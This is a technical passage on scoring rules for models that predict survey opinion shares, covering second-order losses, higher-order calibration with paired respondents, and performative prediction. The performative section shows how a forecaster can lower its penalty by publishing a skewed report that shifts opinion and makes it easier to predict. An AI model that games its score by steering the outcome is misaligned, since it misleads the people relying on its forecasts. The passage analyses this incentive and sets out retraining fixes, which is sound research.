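We could ask the model for its whole belief, meaning a probability for each possible yes share, but a reward based on one respondent's answer can't make the truthful report the unique best one for every belief. If the belief has mean $m$, a report's expected reward is $m$ times its reward if the respondent says yes plus $1-m$ times its reward if the respondent says no. Each report therefore has the same expected reward under any two beliefs with the same mean, so the same reports are best for both.

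*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines losses that other researchers had proposed for this purpose. One type averages an ordinary loss, such as the Brier score, over the reported belief. Because the Brier score is convex, spreading the belief over several shares gives a higher loss than concentrating it on their mean. A model estimating a coin's probability of heads therefore gets the lowest loss by reporting complete certainty that the probability equals the observed frequency, however few tosses it has seen.

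In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same researchers looked for a general impossibility result. Their theorem covers two kinds of loss. The first kind varies continuously and is lower whenever the report's mean gives more probability to the observed answer. The second kind can be lower for a report that gives that answer less probability, as happens when a penalty pushes beliefs to be more spread out. This second kind must also satisfy a condition on how the loss varies between answers.

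The preprint's claim that no loss of either kind is even proper is too strong for the first kind. With two answers, applying the Brier score to the mean of the reported belief satisfies the condition and is proper. The preprint's proof doesn't apply here because it needs a mean below a certain bound, which for this loss is half the mean itself. The loss still isn't strictly proper, because reports with the same mean get the same loss. No loss that uses a single answer can be strictly proper, by the argument from expected rewards above.

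Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to judging a belief about distributions by a single outcome. They say that observing the distributions is impossible even in principle, because each input has one fixed distribution. Surveys offer a way around this, because the shares differ across questions that the policy can't tell apart, and a large survey measures each question's shares almost exactly. A developer could ask the model for the probability that the yes share falls in each of several ranges, then score its answer with a strictly proper scoring rule, using the range in which the share fell as the outcome. In Example B, the best report gives probability 0.6 to the range containing 0.9 and 0.4 to the one containing 0.3.

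Two respondents per question are enough to reveal part of the model's belief. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Two independent doctors will often disagree if the scans are ambiguous, but never if each scan is clear and the model just can't read it. For a yes-or-no survey question, the probabilities are as follows.

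| Belief about the yes share | Both say yes | They differ | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0.50 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Even odds of 0 or 1 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Certain of 0.66 | 43.6% | 44.9% | 11.6% |
| Example B | 52.2% | 27.6% | 20.2% |

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive the same predicted mixture of distributions, the true distributions occur in the predicted proportions. The researchers also define a version for $k$ answers per case, since nobody observes the true distributions directly. This version requires the model to predict correctly how often each combination of $k$ answers will occur.

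They prove that this recovers the first $k$ moments of the mixture. With two respondents, these give its mean and variance. In Example B the variance is $0.522-0.66^2=0.0864$, a standard deviation of 29 points. The mixture's shape remains unknown, because even odds between shares of about 0.95 and 0.37 would produce nearly the same pairs. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and for a yes-or-no question with 100 respondents it averages at most five percentage points.

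The mean and variance are enough to separate disagreement within the group from the model's uncertainty about the share. If we measure uncertainty by $2q(1-q)$, the total in Example B is 0.449. Disagreement within the group accounts for 0.276 of it, and the model's uncertainty about the share accounts for 0.173.

To train such a model, a developer can treat each combination of answers as one outcome and use any strictly proper loss. If a model is already calibrated, the developer only needs to group questions by its current report and count the combinations in new survey data. Large values of $k$ quickly become impractical because the number of combinations grows. With four possible answers, there are 10 combinations for two respondents and 23,426 for fifty. Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on image classification, but surveys suit it well because they already collect many answers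 to each question.

All of this assumes that the model gives a probability to each possible share. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no scoring rule of the usual kind is strictly proper when a belief is only a set of possible distributions with no probabilities attached.

### Predictions that change opinion

A published prediction may change the opinions it describes. If people hear that most of their group supports a measure, some may come to support it too. The theory of proper scores assumes that predictions have no such effects. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

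In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) allow a prediction to affect the outcome. If $f(p)$ is the distribution the forecaster expects after reporting $p$, they call the report honest when $f(p)=p$, meaning that the forecaster expects the prediction to be correct even after people react to it.

Suppose that 70% of a group will say yes if the published prediction is 70%, and that each additional point in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the result:

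$$f(p)=0.7+0.3\,(p-0.7).$$

In this example, the only honest report is 0.70, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.420. The report with the lowest expected penalty is 0.85, which raises the actual share to 0.745 and has a penalty of 0.402. That report is less accurate, but its penalty is lower because it makes the group less divided and therefore easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, there are cases in which the only honest report isn't the best one. When the score is smooth and the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an honest report that gives every answer some probability is almost never the best. Under the Brier score with two answers, however, the error (the gap between the report and the resulting share) is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance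 from 0.5. Here that is $0.3\times0.35=0.105$, which equals the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. In their simulations with five answers and random linear influences, the average error, measured as Euclidean distance, was 0.10.

With two answers and a known limit on the influence, a developer can choose a proper score that makes the error as small as desired. But that score penalizes the same misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might predict poorly where the penalty is small. With three or more answers, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a theoretical model that includes audits.

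A developer can restore honest reporting by changing the training procedure, without changing the score. In the example, suppose the developer publishes the report of 0.85, surveys the group, finds 0.745, and trains the next version of the model to predict that fixed result. The next version reports 0.745, which leads to a survey result of 0.714, and further rounds approach 0.70. Each version learns to match a survey result that its own report can't affect, so it gains nothing by making opinion more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, some forms of online learning, and prediction markets of small traders also lead to honest or nearly honest reports.

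There may be more than one honest report, in which case honesty alone doesn't determine which one to publish. In one example, a newspaper predicts the probability of a bank run, and predictions of 10, 60 and 90% would each prove correct if published. Repeated retraining would move any starting prediction below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%.

This problem doesn't arise for most of the rewards in the preceding sections, because the surveys were finished before training began. It would arise if a developer published a model's predictions and then rewarded them based on later surveys.
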